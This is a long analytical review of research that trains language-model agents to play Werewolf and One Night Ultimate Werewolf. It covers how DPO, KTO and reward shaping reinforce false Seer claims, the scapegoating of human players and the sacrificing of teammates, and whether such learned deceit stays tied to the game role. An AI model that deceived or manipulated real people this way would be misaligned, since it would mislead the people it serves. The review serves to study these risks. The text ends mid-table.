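The 5-point penalty for losing a teammate hardly matters now, because a win is worth 600 points more than a loss. A one-percentage-point increase in the chance of winning more than offsets it. A Werewolf also loses more from its own expulsion (10 points, plus the later survival rewards) than from its partner's. If the village is certain to expel one of the two and their side's chance of winning is the same either way, the Werewolf does slightly better by letting its partner be expelled. Yet none of the strategies Xu and colleagues describe involves accusing a partner, and one is to defend the partner.

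### From the solver to the weights

The solver's policy covers types of statement, but the language model still has to learn to make them. Xu and colleagues train it with direct preference optimization, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues designed for learning from human judgements (*Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). In Werewolf, the solver replaces the human judges. At each speaking turn, the program looks up which group each of the model's three statements belongs to and uses those groups' regrets to determine which statement is better.

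Take a situation *x*, a preferred statement *y*₁ and a rejected statement *y*₂. If π₀ is the model before this training and π the model during it, the training minimises

−log *S*( β log[π(*y*₁|*x*) / π₀(*y*₁|*x*)] − β log[π(*y*₂|*x*) / π₀(*y*₂|*x*)] )

where *S*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) and β, here 0.1, controls how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point. At the start π equals π₀, so the expression in the outer brackets is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred statement and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63. Rafailov and colleagues show that each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger changes for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

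The calculation does not depend on whether a statement is true, so if inventing an inspection result leads to a higher reward than keeping quiet, the model becomes more likely to invent one.

The mathematics also helps to separate the contribution of training from that of the original model. Rafailov and colleagues show that the ideal result of such training gives an answer *y* with reward *r* a probability proportional to

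π₀(*y*|*x*) · e^(*r*/β)

Training therefore multiplies probabilities that the model already had. Suppose the model tells a certain lie in 1 of every 1,000 speeches, and the lie gets a reward of 0.5 while every other speech gets 0. With β at 0.1, the lie's weight grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and the lie appears in about 13% of speeches. The next iteration collects statements from the changed model, so a lie that was too rare to matter can become a strategy.

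### Higher or lower regret

In both the preprint and the published version, Xu and colleagues write that a statement with lower regret is preferable, which conflicts with their own formula. In the example above, claiming to be the Seer has a regret of +10 after round 1 and keeping quiet has −10. The solver therefore always makes the claim, whereas a preference for lower regret would train the model to keep quiet.

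The formula measures regret for *not* having made a move. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar. A player who chose rock and lost to paper has a regret of 1 for not choosing paper, which would have tied, and 2 for not choosing scissors, which would have won. The player should next choose paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. A move with high regret should therefore be played more often, and the appendix by Xu and colleagues contains the same rule.

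The training should prefer statements with higher regret. The sentence about lower regret makes sense only if "regret" has its everyday meaning of being sorry for what one did. It is probably a wording error, because a model trained to prefer lower regret would have learned the strategies that the solver avoids, yet the trained agents' results improved.

### How the Werewolves' strategies changed

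To see what the model had learned, Xu and colleagues collected its statements from 100 games in each iteration, grouped them, and described what the groups contained.

| Werewolf strategy | First iteration | Later iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the role or posing as a Villager | Present, the largest group | Not discussed |
| Posing as the Seer or the Doctor | Present, a smaller group | Developed into false Seer claims with invented results |
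| Revealing by accident that the speaker is a Werewolf | Present | Gone |
| Defending the teammate and shifting suspicion to scapegoats | Absent | Present |

The clearest change is the loss of accidental confessions. Later iterations divide the statements into more groups, which should make a rare type easier to spot, yet this type disappeared. The new groups are weaker evidence of change, because adding groups can split an old strategy in two. Posing as the Seer was already common enough in the first iteration to help form a group, so training refined this bluff rather than created it. Xu and colleagues do not report how many statements fell into each group, so we can't tell how much more often the trained Werewolves lied.

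In the paper's example of a refined bluff, only the Seer, a Villager and a Werewolf remain, and the Villager's vote will decide the game. The Seer has announced that the Villager is innocent, which leaves the Werewolf as the only suspect. The Werewolf replies that it is the real Seer and has found the other claimant to be a Werewolf. It also casts doubt on the Seer's claim by asking why a real Seer would reveal itself so readily.

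In two other examples, the trained agent, playing a Werewolf, cast suspicion on human players. One person, playing a Villager, offered to let the Werewolves win if they revealed themselves. The agent told the others that no true Villager would surrender, called the person a Werewolf and urged everyone to vote them out. When another person chatted about the weather, the agent called the remark odd and asked whether anyone else found it suspicious. In both cases the agent had information showing that the person was not a Werewolf. Xu and colleagues present these exchanges as evidence that people cannot easily manipulate the agent, but the exchanges are also examples of scapegoating. Xu and colleagues do not report how often the agent beat people.

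### The Seer became more direct

The same training also improved honest play. In the first iteration, the Seer mostly either kept its role secret or revealed it and shared what it knew. In later iterations, Xu and colleagues found one group of responses in which the Seer directly accused a Werewolf it had identified, and another in which it hid its role but steered the discussion to protect players it knew to be innocent. By the final iteration, the Seer was also asking all the Villagers to vote together against a strongly suspected Werewolf.

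In one printed speech, the Seer names the Werewolf it has found and warns that the village will lose that night unless everyone votes for that player. In another game, a Doctor vouches for a Seer it has saved. Both players tell the truth and ask to be trusted. The Werewolf asks for trust in much the same way when it lies about having inspected someone. The same model learned both honest and deceptive speech from the same procedure, but the role in the prompt and the payoff attached to that role differ.

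### Better guesses about the Seer and the Doctor

To measure how well the agents infer roles, Xu and colleagues added a step before each vote in which the agent predicts the other players' roles. The agent from each iteration played 100 games against the same opponent, the agent from the final iteration. The results for the Werewolves were:

| Agent | Accuracy in identifying the Seer | Accuracy in identifying the Doctor | Win rate |
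|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration 1 | 0.61 ± 0.09 | 0.49 ± 0.08 | 0.54 ± 0.13 |
| Iteration 2 | 0.68 ± 0.07 | 0.59 ± 0.06 | 0.63 ± 0.09 |
| Iteration 3 | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 0.67 ± 0.07 | 0.73 ± 0.11 |

The opponent stayed the same, so the Werewolves' better guesses cannot be due to easier Villagers. In the last row, the agent plays itself. There is no row for the untrained Llama model because the agent from iteration 1 had already been fine-tuned once.

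Xu and colleagues do not define the ± figures. If they are margins of error, the ranges for the Doctor's first and last results are clearly separate, while those for the Seer and the win rate overlap slightly. A win rate over 100 independent games has a standard error of about 0.05, so the full rise from 0.54 to 0.73 is unlikely to be due to chance, though the change at either single step could be.

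Xu and colleagues suggest that the Seer was easy to identify from the start because Seers often announce themselves, and that the improvement was larger for the Doctor because it is important to eliminate a player who can save victims. The majority side's accuracy in identifying Werewolves also rose, from 0.59 to 0.72, and its win rate rose from 0.18 to 0.27.

### Whom the Werewolves killed

These are predictions, and a Werewolf that correctly identifies the Doctor may still attack somebody else. Xu and colleagues do not report how often the Werewolves killed the players they had identified. Their lay summary gives a tendency to kill player 0 as an example of the predictable habits they wanted to remove, but they do not report whether this tendency disappeared. They show kills only in two complete game logs.

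In the game the village won, the Seer revealed its role on the first day. Both Werewolves publicly supported the Seer and urged the Doctor to protect it. One of them then voted against the Seer and was itself voted out. The other attacked the Seer that night and failed because the Doctor had followed their advice. This was attempted targeted elimination of a player the Werewolf had promised to help keep safe. It was also bad play, because an attack on anyone else would have succeeded unless the Doctor ignored the advice.

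In the game the Werewolves won, they killed the Seer on the first night, when they had no information about anyone else's role. The next day they joined player 0, a Villager, in voting out player 3, who was the Doctor. They then killed another Villager, and on the second day both accused player 0 of leading the campaign against player 3. In fact, nobody had accused player 3 in the discussion, and the Werewolves had cast two of the three votes. The last Villager believed them and helped vote out player 0.

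In making that accusation, both Werewolves said that player 3 had been innocent. This was a slip, because the rules keep an expelled player's role secret and only a Werewolf could have been sure. The model may have stopped confessing outright, but it could still reveal what only a Werewolf knows. The game should have ended before this discussion, because two Werewolves faced two Villagers, which the stated rules count as a win for the Werewolves.

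### How much the training added

Xu and colleagues tested two versions of the first-iteration agent, each with one part removed. The first kept the solver's policy but skipped the fine-tuning. It used the policy to choose a type of statement, then prompted the unchanged language model with earlier examples of that type to imitate. The second skipped the solver and fine-tuned the model on preferences from gpt-3.5.

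| Agent after one iteration | Win rate as Werewolves | Win rate on the majority side |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.54 ± 0.13 | 0.18 ± 0.09 |
| Without fine-tuning | 0.47 ± 0.14 | 0.15 ± 0.09 |
| Without the solver | 0.38 ± 0.16 | 0.12 ± 0.07 |

The solver seems to matter more than changing the weights, though the uncertainties are too large to be sure. An agent playing as a Werewolf did worse when trained on another language model's evaluations of play than one that only imitated examples chosen by the solver.

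A smaller experiment by Xu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In a four-player game with one Werewolf, they varied the initial number of strategies, each of which is a group of statements. With a single group, every statement has the same regret, so the solver has no basis for choosing among them. After the first iteration, the Werewolf won 13% of its games when it started with one group and 22% when it started with two. By the third iteration, the win rates were nearly equal, at 24% and 25%.

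Against villagers played by the final agent, the final agent won 0.73 ± 0.11 of its games as the Werewolves, and the 2023 agent won 0.69 ± 0.12. These results do not show that putting the strategy in the weights produces a stronger Werewolf than using a separate network.

### Why the change to the weights matters

Where the strategy is stored matters for how the model behaves outside the game, even if the win rate is the same. The 2023 agent's strategy was in a separate network that could be removed, but the fine-tuned Llama model's is in its own weights. The weights that produce a false inspection result in Werewolf would also produce its answers to a customer or a patient, so training for the game could affect those answers.

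The change may still depend on the role. The model reads its role before it speaks, so it can learn to invent inspections only when told it is a Werewolf. Training also improved its play in the majority side's roles, which five of the seven players hold in every game. A model that lied only as a Werewolf could fully satisfy the training objective.

The objective would not prevent the lying from spreading, either. Direct preference optimization penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, but Rafailov and colleagues define this penalty over the situations in the training data. Here, those situations all come from Werewolf discussions, so the training contains no ordinary conversations that would keep the model honest outside the game.

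Xu and colleagues tested their Werewolf-trained model only on Werewolf, whereas He and colleagues tried theirs on games left out of training. The published version of Xu and colleagues' paper includes a small game similar to rock-paper-scissors, but as a separate demonstration of the method. They acknowledge that similar techniques could be used for manipulation or misinformation. They also say that their system does not directly transfer to broader applications without additional safeguards, but offer no experiment to support this. Their lay summary suggests that the approach could help build AI for negotiation and diplomacy, where a false claim could harm people who never agreed to play a game of deception.

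## Agents that begin from human play

Xu and colleagues' agents got their bluffs from a language model that had never been trained on Werewolf. Other groups begin with records of human games. Human Werewolves pose as the Seer, frame Villagers and turn on their partners, so an agent that imitates them learns these habits before it receives any reward. Later training can strengthen a habit, leave it unchanged or remove it.

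Three systems begin from human play. In *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a separate strategy network on thousands of recorded games. In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on a smaller set of games in which experts explained every decision. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) started from those same expert games and then let one model play every seat.

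| | Wu and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human data | About 18,800 recorded online games | 331 games annotated by 17 expert players | About 3,200 training samples made from the expert games |
| Language model | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or a fine-tuned ChatGLM-6B, alongside the strategy network | Qwen2.5, in 14B and 72B sizes | Qwen3-4B |
| Game | Nine players, with a Seer, a Witch and a Hunter | Nine players, with a Seer, a Witch and a Guard | Typically six or nine players |
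| What marks a move as good | Human players' choices, the result and many shaping rewards | Hand-written rules, the day's votes and a check by GPT-4o | The result, plus a quality check by GPT-5 |

The Hunter can shoot another player when eliminated, and the Guard protects one player a night, much like the Doctor. Both nine-player versions have three Werewolves, three plain Villagers and three special roles. The Werewolves win by eliminating either all the plain Villagers or all the special roles, which gives them a strong reason to choose victims by role.

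### What human Werewolves do

In the human games that Wu and colleagues recorded, which include about 6,000 hours of speech, Werewolves cast 15.7% of their votes against their own partners. Wu and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to pass as innocent. The rate would be 25% if Werewolves voted at random among the eight other players. Werewolves cast 28.1% of their votes against the Seer and 28.6% against plain Villagers. Since there are three Villagers, the Seer was about three times as likely a target as any one of them.

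At night, the Werewolves killed the Witch in 55.3% of games and the Seer in 32.5%. The platform's rules let them attack one of their own, and 2.5% of Werewolves died this way. Such an attack can trick the Witch into wasting the healing potion and make the victim look innocent.

The expert games show the same tactics in more detail. In one training example from Ye and colleagues, players 1, 6 and 7 are the Werewolves and kill the Seer, player 3, on the first night. Player 7 speaks last, falsely claims to be the Seer and accuses player 5, a Villager, of being a Werewolf. Player 7 also calls the dead Seer a Werewolf, vouches for one partner, player 1, and describes the other, player 6, as a likely Werewolf.

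The example then gives player 7's vote and the reasoning behind it. A real Seer would always vote against a Werewolf they had found, so player 7 must vote against player 5 to win the good players' trust. A model that learns from this example imitates the plan as well as the lie.

### A strategy network trained on human games

Wu and colleagues call their strategy network the Thinker. A language model converts each player's speech into a list of claims, such as which role the speaker claims and whom they accuse. The Thinker then chooses the agent's action or, when the agent speaks, the claims to make about each player. A language model turns those claims into a speech. Its prompt includes an instruction to believe firmly that it is on the good side, whichever side it is really on.

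The Thinker therefore decides whether to pose as the Seer, and the language model supplies the wording. Wu and colleagues found that prompted models seldom used such tactics on their own but spoke convincingly when told to pose as the Seer and accuse a particular player.

Training the Thinker minimises a sum of three terms:

α · *L*(human) + *L*(reward) + β · *L*(roles)

*L*(human) is the average of −log π(*a* | *s*) over moves *a* that people made in situations *s*, so it falls as the network gives those moves higher probability. *L*(reward) comes from proximal policy optimization, and *L*(roles) penalises wrong guesses about who holds which role. The weight α controls how strongly training keeps the network close to human play. It starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.01.

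Training rewards deception directly. Werewolves get +4 for a win and −4 for a loss, +1 for each new day they survive and +0.5 for claiming to be on the good side. They also get points when the networks that estimate roles for the good players assign a higher probability to a Werewolf having a good role. A rise of δ in the total probability that these networks assign to the Werewolf being the Seer earns 4δ. The same rise earns 2δ for the Witch and δ for the Hunter or a Villager.

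If six good players each become 20 percentage points more confident that a Werewolf is the Seer, and correspondingly less confident that it is a Werewolf, δ is 1.2 and the lie earns 4.8 points, more than a win. Yet when Wu and colleagues let α fall to zero, the Werewolves stopped claiming to be the Seer and posed as Villagers instead. Wu and colleagues explain that the Seer is hard to impersonate and that agents struggle to get better at it through reinforcement learning. They kept α at 0.01 so that the Werewolves would keep using the tactic.

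The reward structure may have contributed. The reward depends on changes in belief and does not discount later rewards, so a Werewolf exposed before the end loses everything it gained from its disguise. A Werewolf who claims to be the Seer usually has to contradict the real one, whereas a claim to be a Villager is hard to disprove.

This is the clearest evidence in any of the three systems of where a tactic came from. The false Seer claim came from human play, and the reward alone did not sustain it. The claim may still be a good move, because a network that bluffs clumsily early in training will lose by bluffing and may drop the tactic before learning to do it well.

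The Thinker helped prompted models win more often as Werewolves. In a tournament of roughly 600 games that included GPT-3.5 agents, it raised GPT-3.5's win rate as a Werewolf from 53.4% to 68.6%. In a similar tournament with GPT-4 agents, it raised GPT-4's win rate from 73.6% to 78.4%. Part of the gain came from fewer blunders. Human evaluators found no obvious errors, such as confessing, in 66.7% of the speeches GPT-4 wrote as a Werewolf on its own and in 96.2% of those it wrote with the Thinker's instructions.

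Thirteen people also played in 200 games, each with one person and eight agents. People won 59.4% of their games as Werewolves, compared with 65.0% for the GPT-4 version and 62.6% for the fine-tuned ChatGLM version. Even so, people often found the agents suspicious as Werewolves because they tended to act as a group, such as by all voting for the same player. The agents had learned from people who sometimes voted against their partners, but this evidently didn't disguise them well enough.

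### Labelling single moves

Ye and colleagues trained the language model itself to play strategically. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on about 25,000 examples. Roughly half came from the expert games, and most of the rest was general material unrelated to Werewolf. A few hundred examples covered the game's jargon and strategy, including tips on how a Werewolf can impersonate the Seer to mislead the village.

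The model then played with and against a varied pool of other models. Ye and colleagues collected 20,000 moves from these games, labelled 12,000 as desirable and 8,000 as unacceptable, and trained the model on them with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. Direct preference optimization, which Xu and colleagues used, needs a better and a worse answer to the same situation. *KTO* (2024), in which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, shows that labelling each answer as good or bad can work as well or better. This suits Werewolf, where a player makes each speech only once and nobody sees what an alternative would have achieved.

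The method is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. For a situation *x* and a move *y*, with π₀ and π again standing for the model before and during training, let

*r* = log[π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)]

so that *r* is positive if training has made the move more likely. The loss for each move is

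- 0.7 · [1 − *S*(β(*r* − *z*₀))] if the move is desirable
- 1.0 · [1 − *S*(β(*z*₀ − *r*))] if the move is unacceptable

where *S* and β play the same parts as in direct preference optimization, and *z*₀, the reference point, measures how far the model has moved from π₀ on average. Take β = 0.1 and *z*₀ = 0. Doubling the probability of a desirable speech lowers its loss from 0.35 to about 0.34, and halving that of an unacceptable speech lowers its loss from 0.50 to about 0.48. The weights of 0.7 and 1.0 roughly balance the two sets of labels, since 12,000 × 0.7 is 8,400 and 8,000 × 1.0 is 8,000.

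Most of the labels come from fixed rules. These are the ones that matter most to a Werewolf:

| Move | Desirable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Night kill | Attacking a special role, from the second day on | Attacking nobody |
| Speech, judged by the vote | The speaker is not voted out | The speaker is voted out or gets more than half of the villagers' votes |
| Speech, judged by GPT-4o | No conflict with observable facts | A conflict with observable facts |
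| Vote | No rule specific to Werewolves | Abstaining |

Suppose the model, playing as a Werewolf, gave player 7's speech from the expert game. The speech would count as desirable if the village then voted out player 5, but unacceptable if it voted out player 7. GPT-4o's check might not catch the false Seer claim, because no public fact contradicts it. A Werewolf who misreported yesterday's vote would fail the check, so the training favours lies that other players cannot check.

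The rule for speeches also makes betraying a teammate more attractive than it would be under a reward based only on winning. The rule depends on whether the speaker survives the vote, regardless of what happens to the speaker's partners. If one Werewolf accuses another and the village expels the accused, the accuser's speech counts as desirable and the partner's as unacceptable, even if their side goes on to lose. Ye and colleagues do not report whether the trained model betrayed teammates more often.

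In a tournament with 100 games per pairing, the fully trained 72B model won 61% of its games on average. GPT-4o averaged 49.6%, and the 72B model that had only imitated people averaged 54.6%. An agent modelled on the Thinker averaged 55%, doing well on the village side but playing too aggressively and contradicting itself as a Werewolf.

Fourteen experienced players, who had each played over a thousand games, then played against the model. Against human teams, it won 7 of 10 games as the Werewolves and 5 of 10 as the village. In 30 games with mixed teams, its win rate was 61.8%, and people averaged 54%. Ten games per side are too few to rank the model against experts, but they show that it could deceive people who knew the game well.

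### What imitation contributed and what the labels added

Ye and colleagues tested the model after imitation and again after the labelled training, so some of the effects can be separated. On 51 expert games held out of training, the original 72B Qwen model correctly judged which side other players were on 63.9% of the time. This rose to 79.3% after imitation and was 78.4% after the labelled training. Choosing a victim by role depends on reading other players, and the model's improvement at this came from the human games.

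Imitation also accounts for most of the final model's ability to sound human, which makes it harder to suspect as a Werewolf. In blind tests, people correctly classified GPT-4o as human or AI 76.6% of the time, the imitation-only model 53.0% of the time and the final model 48.9% of the time.

The labels had a clearer effect on play. When the model played the village side against GPT-4o, the share of its votes that went to Werewolves rose from 66.3% to 72.7%. The share of games in which the Witch used the healing potion on the first night rose from 58% to 100%. One of the labelling rules marked this move as desirable, which explains why the model went from making it often, as humans do, to making it every time.

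Ye and colleagues assessed the Werewolves indirectly, by counting mistakes made by GPT-4o's villagers over 50 games.

| GPT-4o's mistakes and successes | Against the imitation-only Werewolves | Against the fully trained Werewolves |
|---|---|---|
| Villagers abstain from voting | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| The Seer's inspections find a Werewolf | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| The Witch poisons an innocent player | 32.0% | 48.0% |
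| The Guard protects a Werewolf | 33.6% | 34.7% |

All four measures moved in the Werewolves' favour, but only the Witch's mistakes changed much. If each percentage is a share of the 50 games, the Witch poisoned an innocent player in 24 games instead of 16, a difference that could be due to chance. The Werewolves seem to have become more misleading, but the results do not show whether they lied more often, lied better or blamed different people.

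Ye and colleagues ran two further experiments with the 14B model. In the first, they labelled every move by a winner as desirable and every move by a loser as unacceptable. The average win rate was 45.8%, compared with 54.5% for the move-by-move labels and 49.6% for imitation alone. In the second, they used their rules to pick out the best moves in the human games but didn't let the model play any games of its own, so it couldn't try moves and see how others responded. Its win rate was just 37.4%.

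### One model in every seat

Jiang and colleagues used the simplest reward of the three groups. They fine-tuned the small Qwen model on expert games, then had copies of it play every seat. Each player received 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, but a player eliminated in an earlier round kept only 75% of the reward.

That discount gives Werewolves a reason to sacrifice one another. Suppose the village is about to expel one of two Werewolves, A or B, and their side would win 72% of the time if A left. A's expected reward from leaving is 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.54. If B leaves instead and A survives to the end, A has the same expected reward with a 54% chance of winning. A Werewolf that maximised its own reward would therefore give up as much as a quarter of its side's chance of winning to save itself.

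Jiang and colleagues report no case of a Werewolf turning on its partner. In their example of teamwork, a Werewolf tells the others that its partner is more credible than player 1. In other examples, one Werewolf poses as the last Seer and another urges all good players to vote out an innocent Villager.

The Werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72% after training. Jiang and colleagues do not say whether the 55% is for the original model or for the model after imitation, so the gain could include what the model learned from people. They did not test the trained model against human players.

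They also compared Werewolves who survived with those who were eliminated.

| Behaviour | Survivors | Eliminated players |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolves conceal their identity | 59% | 35% |
| Werewolves manipulate the vote | 43% | 26% |
| Werewolves support one another | 41% | 32% |
| Villagers protect special roles | 32% | 14% |
| Villagers recognise deception | 51% | 34% |

Jiang and colleagues call these behaviours emergent and write that the trained model increasingly shows them. The figures cannot support a claim about change, because both columns describe players in the same games. They show that Werewolves who deceived well tended to survive, which would be true of untrained players too.

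The broader conclusion that social intelligence can emerge without human supervision is also doubtful for Werewolf. One side always wins, however badly everyone plays, so the reward can reinforce nonsensical play. To prevent this, Jiang and colleagues began with expert play, stopped training early when it became unstable, and gave no credit for turns that GPT-5 judged unnatural, poorly reasoned or badly formatted. Without these measures, training easily failed. The model learned its tactics from human examples, GPT-5's judgments and the game's result, and no experiment separates their effects.

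### Which tactics were copied

All the main hidden-side tactics in these systems already existed in human play. The table shows what is known about how training changed them.

| Tactic | In the human games | Effect of later training |
|---|---|---|
| False Seer claims | Yes, and in the strategy tips | Disappeared from the Thinker without continued imitation; no rates before and after training in the other two systems |
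| Coordinated lying | Yes | Jiang and colleagues compare only survivors with eliminated players |
| Selling out a teammate | Yes, in 15.7% of Werewolves' votes | No measured increase; people noticed the Thinker's Werewolves voting together |
| Killing special roles | Yes, especially the Witch and the Seer | Ye and colleagues rewarded it but give no rates |

Coordinated lying appears in another of the expert games, where a Werewolf posing as the Witch backed a player who had falsely claimed to be the Seer. The village expelled the player the pair accused. Ye and colleagues report a game in which people used a similar plan against the trained model. The three human Werewolves attacked one of their own on the first night. The Witch, played by the model, saved the victim, who then claimed to be the Seer. Both partners supported the claim, and the village voted out the real Seer by six votes to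 three. The model's Villagers worked out the deception the next day and won.

Later training could still have changed how often the models used each tactic. To measure that, we would need each tactic's rate in the human games, after imitation, and after reward training. We have something close to this comparison only for the Thinker's false Seer claims, a lie copied from human play that the reward discouraged.

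Xu and colleagues got a different result when they trained Llama. Their Werewolves started without human games, yet they kept making false Seer claims, which became more elaborate. A plausible reason is that Llama could already produce a fluent false claim, so the reward could reinforce a workable bluff. The Thinker had to assemble its claims one attribute at a time, which left more ways for a bluff to go wrong. Both systems first learned to bluff from people, either from recorded games or from the language model's training text.

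### Does playing both sides tie deceit to the role?

The Thinker uses one network for the Werewolves and another for the good side. Its deceit depends on the role by design, because the Werewolf network never plays any other role. The other two systems each train a single set of weights to play both the deceivers and the players they deceive, as Xu and colleagues' Llama agent does.

There is good reason to think this training makes deceit depend on the model's role. Suppose that lying about the previous night makes a Werewolf more likely to win and a Villager less likely to win by the same amount. In a nine-player game with three Werewolves, updates from the Werewolf seats push the model toward lying, and updates from the other six push it away. A model that ignored its role would tend to stop lying, but a model that reads its role can do better in both roles by lying only as a Werewolf.

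The model also learns to resist deception. In Ye and colleagues' tests, its village-side gains show that the same model got better at finding Werewolves as it got better at playing them. The two skills probably help each other, since a player who knows what gives a liar away can avoid it. These gains are limited in self-play, where every opponent is a copy of the same model. Self-play produced a weaker agent than training with varied models, with average win rates of 48.3% and 53.4% respectively.

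The available evidence is consistent with models lying or telling the truth depending on their role. In the printed game against human Werewolves, all six village players were copies of the trained model that told the truth about their roles. But this is only one game, and neither Ye and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues report how often their models lied on the majority side. Wu and colleagues list Villagers posing as the Seer to protect the real one among the standard tactics of experienced players, so a model that imitates people will also learn some lies for honest roles.

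A model could learn to lie when it is told that it is a Werewolf, or to lie whenever lying would help it get what it wants. Ordinary game records cannot show which rule a model has learned, because the role and the incentive nearly always go together. Even a model that plays every seat in Werewolf never has something to gain by lying without also having a role. Ye and colleagues argue that bluffing in a game is fundamentally different from deception in the real world and should stay confined to games, but their training does not penalize lying elsewhere.

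Researchers could test whether a model has learned to deceive only as a Werewolf or whenever deceit benefits it by giving some Villagers a private bonus for getting an innocent player expelled. A model that had learned the first rule would keep telling the truth as a Villager, while one that had learned the second would start framing players on its own side.

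## Rewarding speech for its effect on other players

In ordinary Werewolf, a player's role determines their side for the whole game. In One Night Ultimate Werewolf, players can swap roles overnight, and some never find out. In *Learning to Discuss Strategically*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained an agent for this game by making honesty and deception separate moves and reinforcing the ones that won. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) rewarded each message directly for changing what other players believed.

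### Roles that change overnight

One Night Ultimate Werewolf has one night, one day of discussion and one vote. The five-player version that Jin and colleagues used has eight roles: two Werewolves, two Villagers, a Seer, a Robber, a Troublemaker and an Insomniac. Each player receives one, and three stay in a pool. The players then act in a fixed order:

1. The Werewolves look for each other.
2. The Seer looks at another player's role, or at two roles in the pool.
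3. The Robber may swap roles with another player, and looks at the new role.
4. The Troublemaker may swap the roles of two other players without looking at them.
5. The Insomniac checks their own role.

Nobody dies at night. The village wins if the vote kills at least one Werewolf, and the Werewolves win if they all survive. A player's final role determines their side. A Robber who takes a Werewolf's role therefore joins the Werewolves, while the former Werewolf joins the village without knowing it and may spend the day lying to their own teammates.

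### Deception as a labelled move

Before each speech, the agent's language model writes down its beliefs about every player's role. A small trained network then chooses one of six tactics, and the language model writes a speech to match. The tactics are evidence, accusation and defence, each in an honest and a deceptive form. A speech counts as honest if it agrees with what the speaker knows or believes, even if the belief is mistaken.

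The network learned from 1,800 speeches in 120 games that GPT-4 played against itself. Each speech received a reward of 1 if the speaker won the game, −1 if the speaker lost and 0 for a draw. The training method, conservative Q-learning, estimates how valuable each tactic is in each situation and lowers its estimates for tactics that rarely appear in the data. This prevents the network from overrating tactics it has hardly seen, but it also keeps the network's choices close to GPT-4's.

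Those habits were already deceptive in the roles that call for deception. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4's speeches that used each tactic.

| Role at the start | Honest, all forms | Deceptive evidence | Deceptive accusation | Deceptive defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 24.8 | 39.1 | 24.2 | 11.9 |
| Robber | 77.3 | 12.0 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Insomniac | 89.2 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Villager | 97.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
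| Seer | 98.4 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Troublemaker | 98.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

GPT-4 deceived in about three quarters of its speeches as a Werewolf and about 2% as a Villager. Its rates as the Robber and the Insomniac fell in between. Jin and colleagues point out that only these two roles can check their cards again, so they may discover that they have become Werewolves. If this explains the rates, how often GPT-4 deceived depended on the side it inferred it was on, regardless of its starting role.

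Jin and colleagues do not report these percentages for the trained agent, though they could easily have counted them using the labels. We therefore can't tell whether training made any role more deceptive.

They do report win rates. One agent played among four others that had no tactic network, in 30 games for each figure.

| How the agent chose its tactic | Win rate among Gemini players | Win rate among GPT-4 players |
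|---|---|---|
| It chose none | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| At random | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| The language model chose | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| The trained network chose | 0.70 | 0.50 |

With 30 games, each figure has a standard error of about 0.09, so the differences between the last two rows could be due to chance. Among Gemini players, most of the gain came from having the language model pick a tactic before speaking, which requires no training. In separate tests with preset roles, the trained network helped the village more than the Werewolves. This is some evidence that the network did not mainly learn to lie, although Jin and colleagues suggest that the Werewolves had less room to improve.

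### Three lies by the trained agent

In the first of three printed examples, the agent was a Robber who had taken a Werewolf's role. It claimed to be the Seer and vouched for player 2 to try to draw out the Insomniac. In the same position, an agent without the network announced that it had swapped roles with player 4, which would reveal it as the new Werewolf to anyone who knew player 4's original role.

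In the second example, the agent had started as the Seer and had seen that player 4 was the Robber. It chose a deceptive accusation, casting suspicion on player 2, about whom it knew nothing. The night's events match one of the preset games, in which player 2 was the Werewolf, so the suspicion the agent invented to help its own side happened to be correct.

In the third, the agent had started as a Werewolf, but the Robber had taken its role, so the agent now belonged to the village. When the original Seer accused it, the agent claimed to be the Seer and called its accuser the Werewolf. In the preset game with these swaps, the accuser was innocent and the real Werewolf was the former Robber. If the village had believed the agent and voted out only the accuser, the agent and its new teammates would have lost. Jin and colleagues present this reply as bold, proactive play, and it may be that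 as an answer to an accusation. But it also shows how an agent can betray its teammates by mistake when it acts on an outdated role.

### When lying pays

Jin and colleagues also analysed a three-player game in which players 1 and 2 start as Werewolves and player 3 as the Robber. Player 3 can keep the Robber role or swap roles with either Werewolf. If player 3 swaps with player 1, players 2 and 3 are Werewolves and player 1 is alone on the village side.

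They looked for equilibria, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In the first case, nobody may speak. In the equilibrium they describe, the Robber swaps roles with a randomly chosen Werewolf and votes against that player. The two original Werewolves, players 1 and 2, vote against each other. Player 1 votes against player 2 because they are on opposing teams after either swap. If the Robber took player 1's role, player 2 is still a Werewolf and player 1 is not. If the Robber took player 2's role, player 2 is the lone villager. The player who lost the Werewolf role gets two votes and dies. The original Robber always wins, for a payoff of 1, and each original Werewolf wins half the time, for an average payoff of 0.

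Now let the Robber speak. Let α be the probability that the original Werewolves then assign to the Robber having kept its role. In the equilibrium that Jin and colleagues derive for values of α between 1/4 and 1/2, each original Werewolf votes against the Robber with probability

*q* = (1 − 2α) / 2α

and the Robber's expected payoff is 1 − *q* − *q*².

| α, belief that the Robber kept its role | *q*, chance of a vote against the Robber | Robber's payoff |
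|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | −1 |
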